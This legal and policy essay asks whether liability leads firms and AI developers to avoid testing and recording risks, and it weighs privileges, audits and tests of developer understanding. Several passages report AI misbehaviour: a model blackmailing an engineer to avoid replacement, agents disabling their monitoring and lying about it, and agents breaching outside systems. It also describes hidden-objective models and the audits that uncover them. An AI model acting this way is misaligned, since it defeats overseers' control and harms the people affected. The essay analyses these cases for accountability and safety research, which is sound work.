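Viscusi lists eleven punitive awards of at least $100 million in motor vehicle injury cases, and a company's risk analysis figured in five of them. The other six awards, for which he mentions no such analysis, ranged from $100 million to $290 million. The list leaves out trials in which a company had done an analysis and the jury awarded little or nothing, so it cannot show how much an analysis raises the risk of a large award. Some of the awards later shrank. A California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages over the Pinto, but Ford ended up owing $3.5 million.

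Viscusi thinks these verdicts taught carmakers to stop writing about safety. In an internal memo that became public in 2014, GM told staff writing reports to avoid terms such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "Corvair-like", "deathtrap" and "you're toast". Staff classed a faulty ignition switch as a "convenience" issue, though it could cut a car's power and disable its airbags. GM knew by 2007 that a recall would cost about $100 million. It began one only in 2014, after linking 13 deaths to the switch.

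Viscusi looked for a recent GM study that weighed the costs and risks of such a defect and found none, but he admits that nobody knows whether fear of lawsuits produced this culture. GM's staff might have avoided the word "defect" because the law requires carmakers to report safety defects to the government within five days, or because they didn't want to pay for a recall. Silence was a poor way to save money, since GM's recalls in 2014 cost it about $4.1 billion.

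Researchers can come closer to isolating the effect of liability by comparing places with different laws. In a 2012 article, Viscusi reports that he compared states that allow punitive damages with states that do not, on measures such as chemical accidents and accidental deaths, and found no significant deterrent effect. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who found that accidental deaths, excluding car crashes, fell in states that limited liability in certain ways. But these studies measured accidents, not how many tests firms ran or memos they wrote. A company that sells the same car or chatbot in every state also has little reason to change what it records because of one state's law.

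### Engineers who were told not to read patents

American patent law once gave companies an unusually clear reason to avoid learning about other people's patents. A judge can triple the damages for wilful infringement, and infringement is wilful only if the company knew of the patent. In 1983 the federal appeals court for patent cases added that a company with such knowledge had to take care to find out whether it was infringing, so an engineer who read a patent could create a legal duty for his employer.

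The law professor Mark Lemley and the lawyer Ragesh Tangri wrote that for a potential infringer, "ignorance is bliss". Stanford Law School, which quotes them, also describes a survey by its professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, in which 37% of scientific researchers in electronics and software said someone had instructed them not to read patents. In federal court in Delaware, the patent owner VLSI alleged that Intel forbade its employees to read patents held by others, and that employees had admitted the purpose was to avoid triple damages.

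Liability is an easier explanation here than in the car cases, because reputation has little to do with it. Nobody thinks less of a company because its engineers read patents. Cost explains why a company would not pay for a patent search, but not why it would forbid an engineer to read a patent he had already found.

The work of reading patents may still affect how often companies tell researchers not to read them. Ouellette found more concern about wilful infringement in electronics and software than in biotechnology and chemistry, although the same law applies to all of them. A phone can involve thousands of patents and a drug only a few, so a drug company gets more from reading the relevant ones. Her survey also relied on researchers' memories, and some who were told not to read patents may have read them anyway.

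The law has since changed twice. In *In re Seagate* (2007), the appeals court dropped the duty of care and required patent owners to prove at least "objective recklessness". Seaman's *Willful Patent Infringement and Enhanced Damages After In Re Seagate* notes that many observers expected judges and juries to find wilful infringement far less often. In *Halo v. Pulse* (2016), the Supreme Court discarded the *Seagate* test but limited higher damages to egregious cases, according to The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Patent Litigation Best Practices* (2020).

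Knowing about a patent is therefore no longer enough to justify extra damages. But knowledge is still required, as Wolters Kluwer's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages* explains, so a company still gains something by not reading patents. The practice was still common when Ouellette published her survey ten years after *Seagate*, but without an earlier survey to compare with hers, nobody can tell whether it had declined.

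Some patent owners now argue that a ban on reading patents is wilful blindness. Motiva made this argument against the electronics maker HTC in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas. RPX's *Gilstrap Seeks to Avoid a “Legal Quagmire” by Extending Willful Blindness* (2019) reports that Judge Rodney Gilstrap let the claim go ahead in 2019, but that the suit ended in a voluntary dismissal soon afterwards, so no jury decided it. Other courts have disagreed about such policies. Under *Global-Tech*, the deep fryer case, the patent owner must show that the company believed it was probably infringing, and a company that bans all patent reading may have no belief about any particular patent.

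An AI developer that banned all testing on medical questions could make the same defence. Karshtedt's *Enhancing Patent Damages* proposes extending the higher damages to companies that recklessly fail to search for patents. This would weaken the defence by moving a rule about known risks closer to a duty to investigate.

### Breach reports that lawyers prefer not to have

After a cyberattack, companies usually bring in outside experts to find out how the attackers got in. The company's lawyers often hire and direct these experts, because American law lets a company withhold communications with its lawyers and material prepared for a lawsuit. But in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report by such experts, and other courts made similar rulings.

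For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022 to learn how the industry had responded. All 23 lawyers they asked said they did not always encourage a written final report. About half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

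Lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. One worried that a report would recommend nine measures, the client would take only three, and one of the other six might have stopped a later attack. When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it closely. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable.

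The secrecy makes it harder to prevent the next attack. Investigators said that spoken advice is lost when employees leave, and that a list of 7,000 internet addresses is too long to read out over the phone. Technical staff also find it harder to persuade managers to pay for better security without a document from an outside expert. Lawyers are more willing to allow a report when the client had good defences, so the worst failures are the least likely to be documented.

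The Capital One ruling made plaintiffs more likely to read companies' reports but did not make the reports more expensive to write, so it helps to separate liability from other motives for not writing them. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases ended in a written report before the ruling and that at least 75% ended without one afterwards. This is good evidence that legal exposure changed what companies wrote down, though it comes from lawyers' recollections, not a count of reports.

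Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews cannot show how common a practice is across the industry or prove what causes it, and that they did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. Some interviewees suspected that specialist law firms exaggerated the need for secrecy because it kept them in charge of investigations.

The lawyers' advice has remained cautious. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, the data breach blogger Dissent (2025) reports that two lawyers at the firm Greenberg Traurig suggest companies assume their communications with investigators are not protected, and give important updates by phone when possible because emails are easy to forward.

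The evidence that liability discourages investigation is much weaker for testing done before an attack. Most people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought fear of liability rarely stopped companies from checking their defences, because preventing a breach mattered far more than keeping a bad result out of court. But a few lawyers disagreed, and several toned down the results. One received an assessment full of red warnings, called it "a plaintiff's dream" and told the testers to leave it as a draft.

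An AI developer's tests before release resemble these security checks more than an investigation after a breach. The interviews therefore suggest that a developer would still test its chatbot on seizure drugs, but its lawyers might want a milder report on the 30 dangerous schedules. A milder report is less harmful than not testing, as long as the engineers who could fix the chatbot still learn how serious the problem is.

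### What cyber insurance suggests about AI

Weil hopes that insurers will reward developers for showing that their models are safe. Two of the cybersecurity researchers, Schwarcz and Wolff, doubt it in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). They recall that the American government had similar hopes for cyber insurance in 2012, when officials expected insurers to learn which defences worked and charge less to companies that used them.

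Most cyber insurers set their prices by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. A company that improved its security often paid the same premium, so insurance gave it little reason to improve. Insurers also lacked good data on attacks. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many premiums in response.

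In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write that insurers could not always learn which defences had been in place during an attack, because the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept that information out of the record. They fear that greater liability for AI would likewise lead insurers to help developers avoid lawsuits instead of accidents.

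They would prefer laws that require developers to report incidents and to test and audit their models. They expect regulators to make mistakes too, but think regulators could at least collect the data that insurers never managed to. A reply on the Institute for Law & AI's website gives a more hopeful account of insurance, though its author also wants policymakers to intervene and does not argue for "blind optimism".

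The comparison is more convincing for rare disasters than for the epilepsy case. An insurer could pay a doctor to check a chatbot's answers in 1,000 conversations about seizure drugs and set the premium accordingly, but it could not price the risk of an attack on a water system that way.

### Why chemical companies lacked safety data

Lin cites a 1998 Environmental Protection Agency count in which only 7% of high-volume chemicals had a full set of public data on basic toxicity. The count covers more products than any other evidence about avoiding knowledge, but it reveals the least about motives because it included only public data. A company that had tested its chemical and kept the results private looked the same as one that had never tested it.

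A full set of basic tests, the expense that Lin blames, cost roughly $200,000 per chemical, a small but real expense for a product that a company sells by the million pounds. Regulation is another possible reason. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that regulators are more likely to respond to a company's bad news with fines and new restrictions than with praise. A manufacturer might stay quiet because it fears a ban, even if nobody could ever sue it.

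The agency then asked companies to supply the missing data voluntarily, and they agreed to do so for more than 2,000 chemicals. The law on liability had not changed, which suggests that liability was not decisive. The agency had also threatened to make testing compulsory, and publicity about the gap had embarrassed the industry.

### The allegations about Meta's researchers

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that the company's lawyers had limited research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said the lawyers had begun screening, editing and sometimes blocking such studies after 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked Meta's internal research about teenagers on Instagram. They said the lawyers also suggested ways to bring sensitive studies under attorney-client privilege. Two researchers said a manager had told them to delete a recording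 in which a German teenager described adults propositioning his younger brother, who was under ten.

Meta said the allegations were based on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It added that if anyone had deleted data about children under 13, they had done so to comply with privacy law.

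Both accounts could be true, since a company can approve 180 studies and still limit what researchers can ask in the ones that worry its lawyers.

Haugen's leak led to both lawsuits and months of terrible publicity, and either could explain the closer legal review that followed. A ruling in another case gives more direct evidence about liability. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold messages in which lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers in order to reduce the company's potential liability. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had destroyed any findings.

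### What AI developers disclose

AI developers have often published results that make them look bad. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one test. The model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and threatened to reveal his affair. The engineer was fictional, so nobody could sue over the threat, and the report helped Anthropic look candid. The report is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do with a log that a patient could use in court.

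OpenAI's disclosures are better evidence because they concern things its agents did. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later it described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation. That admission could have cost OpenAI money under a rule that increased developers' liability for opaque models.

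OpenAI made these disclosures despite the threat of liability, but that threat may still have affected what it disclosed. The company chose which cases to publish, and nobody outside it knows how many it left out. It was also under heavy pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A company whose failures are already in the news may gain more by looking honest than it loses by giving plaintiffs evidence. California's reporting law may also have encouraged the disclosures, though it covers only some incidents.

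In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI could have kept quiet because it feared lawsuits or embarrassment, or it could have taken weeks to notice what its agent had done, as the company says happened with Hugging Face. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know when somebody at OpenAI first understood what had happened and who decided what to do next.

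California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack cites the company's past warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and its admissions that it lost control of agents during tests. Other developers can see that a candid warning may help prove an attack was foreseeable, although a company that stayed silent would still have to explain why it didn't foresee what its competitors had foreseen.

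The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also seeking internal records. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Anthropic has said the investigation could be costly and force it to change its models, Axios reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

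In an investigation into deception, a log of dangerous schedules hurts a developer most if it was telling customers at the time that its chatbot handled medical questions safely. The developer could remove the contradiction by publishing the log or dropping the claim. But a developer that made the claim without running the test would have no log to hand over, and the commission would have to argue that the developer had no basis for the claim.

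## Whether protecting self-testing brings more of it

A developer would have less reason to avoid testing its chatbot on seizure drugs if the law protected those who look for dangers. It could do so in four ways:

- Privilege. The developer keeps its log of dangerous tapering schedules, but the patient cannot use it in court.
- Reduced penalties. The developer reports the schedules to a regulator, fixes the chatbot and pays a smaller fine or none.
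- Certification. An approved body checks the developer's precautions, which gives the developer some protection if someone later sues.
- Outside testing. People who do not work for the developer test the chatbot and may publish what they find.

### How lenders test themselves for discrimination

In 1996 Congress created a privilege for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. A bank might send a Black tester and a white tester with the same income and credit history to ask about a mortgage, then compare how its staff treated them. As the Federal Reserve Board explained when writing the rules, government agencies cannot obtain the results to check whether the bank complies with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neither an agency nor a loan applicant can obtain them for a case alleging that the bank broke that law.

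Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1002.15*, the test must be voluntary, so one that a government authority requires does not count. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also requires the test to create information that the bank did not already have. A bank can do this by sending testers to a branch, but not by running a statistical study of old loan files.

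If the results show that a violation more likely than not occurred, the bank keeps the privilege only if it takes corrective action. According to BankersOnline, a trade publication, the bank must identify and address the policies or practices that probably caused the problem. It must also compensate real customers who were probably victims. A bank loses the privilege if it publishes the results or uses them to defend itself.

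Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that found 30 dangerous schedules could keep its log out of court if it fixed the chatbot, but not if it released the chatbot unchanged. The rule would cover only staged conversations. A developer that searched its users' real conversations for dangerous schedules would be in the same position as a bank that studied its old loan files, so the patient could still obtain the results.

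The privilege would also cover less as the law required more testing. In 2025 Amodei wanted only disclosure. In a June 2026 essay, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), he calls for compulsory tests by outsiders and the power to block unsafe models. If Congress adopted his plan, a privilege modelled on the lenders' would cover only the tests that developers ran voluntarily.

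Nobody appears to have published figures on how many lenders use the privilege, so it is hard to say whether it led to more testing. BankersOnline reported at the time that the Federal Reserve kept the privilege narrow because it expected lenders to carry out ordinary compliance checks anyway. That is a sensible reason to protect only the tests that lenders would otherwise be afraid to run, but the Federal Reserve was guessing which tests those were.

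The privilege is still in force, though lenders may now need it less. In its July 2026 examination procedures, the CFPB (2026) stopped following the parts on disparate impact, where a neutral policy disproportionately harms one group. A lender with less to fear from examiners has less reason to test, as well as less reason to hide the results.

### What happened when states protected environmental audits

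The evidence on pollution is better, because some states protected companies' environmental audits and others did not. Companies often cited the case of the brewer Coors, which studied its emissions in Colorado in the early 1990s and reported that they were much higher than anyone had thought. The state fined Coors about $1 million but later reduced the fine. By 1998 more than 20 states had passed laws to encourage such audits. Most of these laws made the audits privileged and gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they found and reported.

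The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws but offered its own incentive in 1995. If a company promptly disclosed and corrected a violation it had found itself, the agency would waive the punitive part of the fine and generally not recommend prosecution. The agency could still recover whatever the company had gained by breaking the rules. The policy excluded repeat violations, serious harm and crimes by individuals.

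In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed 988 manufacturing plants to see whether the state measures had worked. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report the results for states with an audit law, states with only an official policy, and states with neither:

| | Audit law | Policy only | Neither |
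|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Plants that audited at the time of the survey | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Auditing plants that had ever disclosed a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |

Auditing had grown slightly everywhere, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Among managers who knew that their state had an audit law, 62% said it had made no difference to their audits. Finding violations before an inspector did was a much stronger motive, and respondents at 90% of plants called it very important.

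Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, which paid for the survey but did not write the questions. Only 41% of the plants contacted took part, and they were all heavily regulated, so most had good reason to audit anyway. The state laws could not stop federal officials from using an audit, and in states with these laws, 47% of the plants that did not audit still cited fear that officials would obtain the results. The survey is therefore good evidence that partial protection did little, but weaker evidence about what full protection would do.

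Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied pollution instead of asking managers about audits. They followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003, controlling for lasting differences between them and for changes over time. Privilege and limited immunity were associated with less toxic pollution and fewer government inspections. Sweeping immunity was associated with more of both, perhaps because a company that faces no penalty for violations it reports has less reason to prevent them.

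The two studies may not conflict. A privilege could reduce pollution by making audits more thorough and frank, even if no more plants carried them out. That would fit what happened in cybersecurity, where lawyers toned down reports but rarely stopped companies from checking their defences. But Guerrero and Innes did not observe the audits, so this explanation is unproven.

The EPA had some success when it combined lower penalties with a threat. In 1996 it wrote to 22 steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for violations they disclosed and warning that inspections would follow in 1997. Twelve mills disclosed violations, and none of them was due to pay a penalty for what it disclosed. In a similar scheme for rock crushers in Missouri, 45 companies came forward and paid about $20,000 each on average, while the last holdout settled for about $400,000. Nobody tried the threat without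 the lower penalties, so the threat may account for most of the disclosures.

An AI regulator could copy this approach by announcing that it will test chatbots' answers about medication next year and offering lower fines to developers that report problems before then. The threat would be credible only if the regulator had the power and staff to run those tests.

### Who loses when the results stay secret

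In *Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws*, the EPA warns that some of the state laws can impede prosecutions and limit what the public learns about environmental harm. For example, a family living beside a factory might never learn that the company's own audit had found a leak.

People harmed by AI already have trouble getting evidence. In its campaign for strict liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see", because the important safety decisions are hidden inside a few companies. A legal privilege for self-testing would hide more of those decisions.

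Supporters of privilege reply that without it the developer might never have run the test. The patient would then have no log to use in court, and nobody would have fixed the chatbot. This reply is weaker if many developers would have tested anyway.

In the earlier example, a test and a partial fix cut the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million. Victims win 90% of the time if they can use the test record, and 70% of the time if they cannot or if no record exists.

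| | Harm to victims | Damages they recover | Loss they bear themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million |
| Test with secret results | $5 million | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Test with results available in court | $5 million | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |

The privilege saves victims $1.5 million if the developer would not otherwise have tested, but costs them $1 million if it would have tested anyway. Across many such developers, victims gain overall only if more than 40% of those that test would not have done so without the privilege.

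About 80% of the plants in states with no protection were already auditing. If AI developers were like those plants, protection would lead at most 20% of them to start testing, and victims would lose overall. The share could be higher for the tests that lawyers fear most, which is an argument for a narrow privilege like the lenders'.

Secrecy would also harm victims less in AI than in some other industries, because the patient's expert could repeat the test if the court gave him access to the same version of the model. But repeating the test would not show whether a manager had seen the original results before release. The privilege would therefore weaken claims for punitive damages the most, though the corrective action rule would lift the secrecy if the manager had done nothing.

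### Dana's exchange of liability for testing

In *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (2010), the law professor David Dana proposes reducing some of a company's liability in return for testing, while letting the public see the key results. He was writing about nanotechnology, which uses engineered particles as small as 1/80,000 of the width of a human hair. The few early studies completed by then suggested that some of these particles could pass through the body's protective barriers and lodge in the brain or lungs.

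Dana opposed keeping these products off the market until their makers had proved them safe, because scientists could not fully evaluate the risks in a reasonable time. He wanted companies to study their products before and after release. He argued that fear of liability discourages this research most when victims are unlikely to trace their injuries to a product without the manufacturer's research, and when companies are liable almost only for known risks.

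His scheme would be voluntary, and its main terms are:

- Congress, not an agency, would specify which claims a company escapes by testing, and these would be limited to claims that it had failed to test or monitor its product.
- People could still sue over how a company responded to a danger it actually knew about.
- The government would oversee the tests, and the public would have reasonable access to the key information.
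- Every company would have to carry liability insurance, with a subsidy for those that tested.

In the epilepsy case, these terms would let the patient sue if the agreed tests had found dangerous schedules and the developer had ignored them. If the tests had missed the problem, he could not argue that the developer should have run more tests. He would lose that claim, but other users would benefit from whatever the tests did find.

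Dana expects critics to object that regulators know too little to supervise the companies. He answers that regulators can demand cooperation and disclosure in exchange for liability relief. Publishing the results would also let outside scientists spot a company that had done too little to earn its protection.

A harder problem is that where victims can rarely trace their injuries, an untested product brings few successful lawsuits, so protection from claims about failing to test is worth little to the company. The company fears the knowledge that testing would create, and Dana's proposal would still leave it liable for ignoring that knowledge. The insurance subsidy might therefore have to be the main incentive to take part. Dana expects early recruits to be hard to find and suggests special incentives for them.

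### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

Several proposals would make a similar exchange with AI developers. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) contrasts the "stick" of ordinary liability with the "carrot" of immunity in return for audits and disclosure. Under *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards against lowering their standards to attract business.

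Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored a California bill, SB 813, with a much broader shield. In the version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification was a defence against any claim for personal injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. It could therefore have protected a reckless developer, which even Illinois's SB 3444 would not have done. The epilepsy patient would probably have lost his case if the chatbot had been certified when he had his seizure.

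The committee's analysis warned that immunity makes people less careful and leaves the injured to bear losses that are not their fault. It also found that the checks on certifiers were weak, since certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry. Fathom hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations were qualified. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which seldom agree about liability, both opposed the bill.

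By May 2025 the bill's legal protection had narrowed to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom would try again with a different form of legal protection.

The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 has no shield. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text. The state has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", and no developer has to hire one. If somebody sues, the fact that an audit took place under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the patient can point out that the auditors never asked about seizure drugs.

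Developers get so little for an audit under this law that many may not bother. Insurers could give them another reason to pay for one by requiring it for coverage, and nobody would lose the right to sue. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The think tank wants governments to license verifiers so that insurers can see what they are covering. But cyber insurers had similar reasons to check their customers' defences and mostly failed to do it well.

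The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. SB 813's original shield carried that risk, because if a certifier missed a danger, the victims could have sued no one except perhaps the certifier. The final law avoids this by leaving the decision to the jury.

### The Treasury's refusal

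In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, opposed any exemption from liability for AI developers. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," he told a House committee on 15 September (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He urged both houses of Congress not to consider a waiver. A week later, Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent had repeated the point on CNBC and added that the companies could slow down whenever they liked.

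Bessent said the companies had asked for an exemption while warning that AI might destroy the world. Bracken describes a much smaller request. Amodei had called for slower development and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He probably had antitrust law in mind, since developers risk breaking it when they share safety information, as Ball points out. Such a waiver might let Anthropic tell OpenAI about a dangerous test result, but it would not stop a patient from suing either company. OpenAI's earlier support for the Illinois shield was closer to what Bessent described.

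His argument is strong against a broad exemption like the one in the first version of SB 813. It is weaker against a privilege that depends on fixing the problem, because the developer would still owe damages for the harm it caused. He also assumes that victims can prove their claims.

### Outsiders who may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders access without getting a liability shield in return. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic says that it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and that its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

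OpenAI then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI says that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that the company can redact confidential information and request delays.

How much the public learns depends on what counts as confidential. In June Anthropic proposed a rule under which evaluators would protect secrets such as a model's architecture but could generally publish everything else, including concerns about the developer's conduct. A company that could also redact embarrassing test results would have something close to a privilege, without having to fix the problem first. The scope of the evaluation matters as well, because assessors looking for signs that a model might escape its developer's control are unlikely to discover that it recommends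 a bad schedule for a seizure drug.

Funding is another weakness. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, and Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that OpenAI paid for the credits. METR still published findings that embarrassed the company. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for computing and access has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

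A published report makes it hard for a developer to claim that it did not know of a danger, and plaintiffs can read it too. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that risk, which suggests that some developers will allow thorough tests without legal protection. But both were under unusual pressure after the summer's attacks, and a developer that gets less public attention might not make the same choice.

Other outsiders test models without an invitation, and a developer could accuse them of breaking its terms of use or even of hacking. *Liability rules and standards*, from the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, notes that a safe harbour can protect independent researchers as well as AI companies. If a researcher with that protection found the tapering schedules and published the results, the patient could use them in court, or read them before he stopped taking the drug.

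## Whether a developer's understanding can be measured

An outside researcher who gets a chatbot to write a dangerous tapering schedule shows that the chatbot can do so, but not how well its developer understands the chatbot. A law that ties a duty to understanding needs a test of that understanding that a regulator or court can apply, and researchers have so far produced only partial ones.

### What a test would have to do

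Hubinger's standard would not prescribe a method, partly because the best methods may change and developers will resist a standard that ties them to one. It would require more understanding of more capable models and cover the worst case. Whatever the method, the understanding must be good enough to catch dangerous failures.

These requirements are hard to combine in a legal rule. A court could most easily apply a test if the law named one method and one set of inputs, so that two experts got the same answer, but Hubinger does not want the method or the inputs fixed. Requiring more understanding of more capable models also means measuring capability accurately, which is getting harder.

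Researchers have not agreed on what counts as explaining a model. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that it did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation". It did not expect anyone to prove from a complex model's weights why the model behaves as it does, and was looking for something weaker. Courts also accept less than that kind of proof, but they need to know what would count against an explanation.

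### Predicting what the model will do

The simplest candidate test is to make the developer predict its chatbot's answers in conversations that an independent expert has chosen. A judge could score the predictions without knowing anything about neural networks.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of understanding when failures are rare. If the chatbot writes a dangerous schedule in 30 of 1,000 conversations, anyone who predicts a safe answer every time will be right 97% of the time without knowing anything about the model. It would be fairer to ask the developer which conversations will go wrong. If it names 40, and these include 24 of the 30 dangerous ones, it clearly knows something about when the chatbot fails.

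Hubinger doubts that predicting a model's behavior amounts to understanding it. Somebody who had read a lot of internet text might predict a language model's answers quite well, because the model learned from the same kind of text. A developer could also train a second, similar model and watch what it does, which would improve the predictions without explaining the behavior. That objection hardly matters for the epilepsy patient, because a developer that can predict which conversations will produce dangerous schedules can add a warning to them, even if it doesn't know why they go wrong.

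The objection matters more for models with hidden aims, because success at predicting a model's ordinary answers may not carry over to the rare case in which it acts on those aims. Examiners may also be unable to stage that case. Hubinger borrows an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is publicly known to have factored. A model could behave well until someone showed it the factors. It could check them instantly, but examiners could not supply them, so they would never see how it behaves afterwards. A real model is unlikely to wait for that particular signal, but it might wait for something else that is hard to fake, such as a long history of genuine business emails.

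In a comment on his own post, Hubinger suggested a more demanding version, in which the developer would have to fix a failure only by removing training data. If it correctly predicted that deleting certain forum posts would stop the chatbot from giving tapering schedules, it would have shown that it knew what the chatbot had learned from those posts. But checking the prediction would mean retraining the model, which he conceded seemed too expensive to do literally.

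### Replacing the parts an explanation calls irrelevant

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests an explanation of what happens inside the model. Suppose the developer says that certain parts of its chatbot detect that the user has mentioned a doctor, that these parts suppress the warning, and that nothing else in the model affects it. An examiner could check this in three steps:

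1. She runs conversations that mention a doctor and counts how often the warning is missing.
2. She runs them again, but replaces the activity in every part that the developer called irrelevant with activity recorded during randomly chosen conversations.
3. In the parts that the developer called relevant, she substitutes activity from other conversations that also mention a doctor.

If the explanation is right, these replacements should make almost no difference. Suppose the warning was missing in 90% of the conversations before the replacements. If it is missing in 88% afterwards, the explanation passes the test. If the figure drops to 35%, the developer has either left out something important or misdescribed what the relevant parts respond to. *Some notes on a very cool looking paper! Causal Scrubbing (CS)* gives the procedure in about a dozen lines of pseudo-code, but applying it to a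 large model is not simple.

Hubinger's main complaint is that a developer can pass by claiming that every part of the model matters to every answer. The examiner then has nothing to replace, so the explanation gets a perfect score despite explaining nothing. One reader replied that Redwood was experimenting with penalizing large explanations and with letting an opponent restore parts that the explanation had dismissed, to see whether they changed the result. The reader acknowledged that these remedies did not answer every concern.

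The result also depends on which conversations the examiner uses. An explanation could hold in 10,000 ordinary conversations and fail in one where the model deceives somebody. The method applies only to explanations of internal mechanisms, so a developer whose confidence came from how it trained the model would have nothing to submit.

### Anthropic's auditing game and later audits

The exercise Amodei described, in which teams looked for a planted flaw, is the best-known example of an auditing game. Marks, Treutlein, Hubinger and colleagues report it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

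The researchers gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward model, the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training. They invented 52 such errors, including one that gives recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They first trained the model on documents describing the errors, then trained it to exploit most of them and to conceal its objective when asked. The model also exploited errors left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just specific habits.

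Four teams that did not know the objective then had up to three days to investigate. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into odd behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into concepts that people can name.

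The result supports Hubinger's fear about audits in which outsiders may only question the model, though one team's failure is weak evidence. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data contained documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. A developer whose model picked up a bad aim by accident would have no such documents to find.

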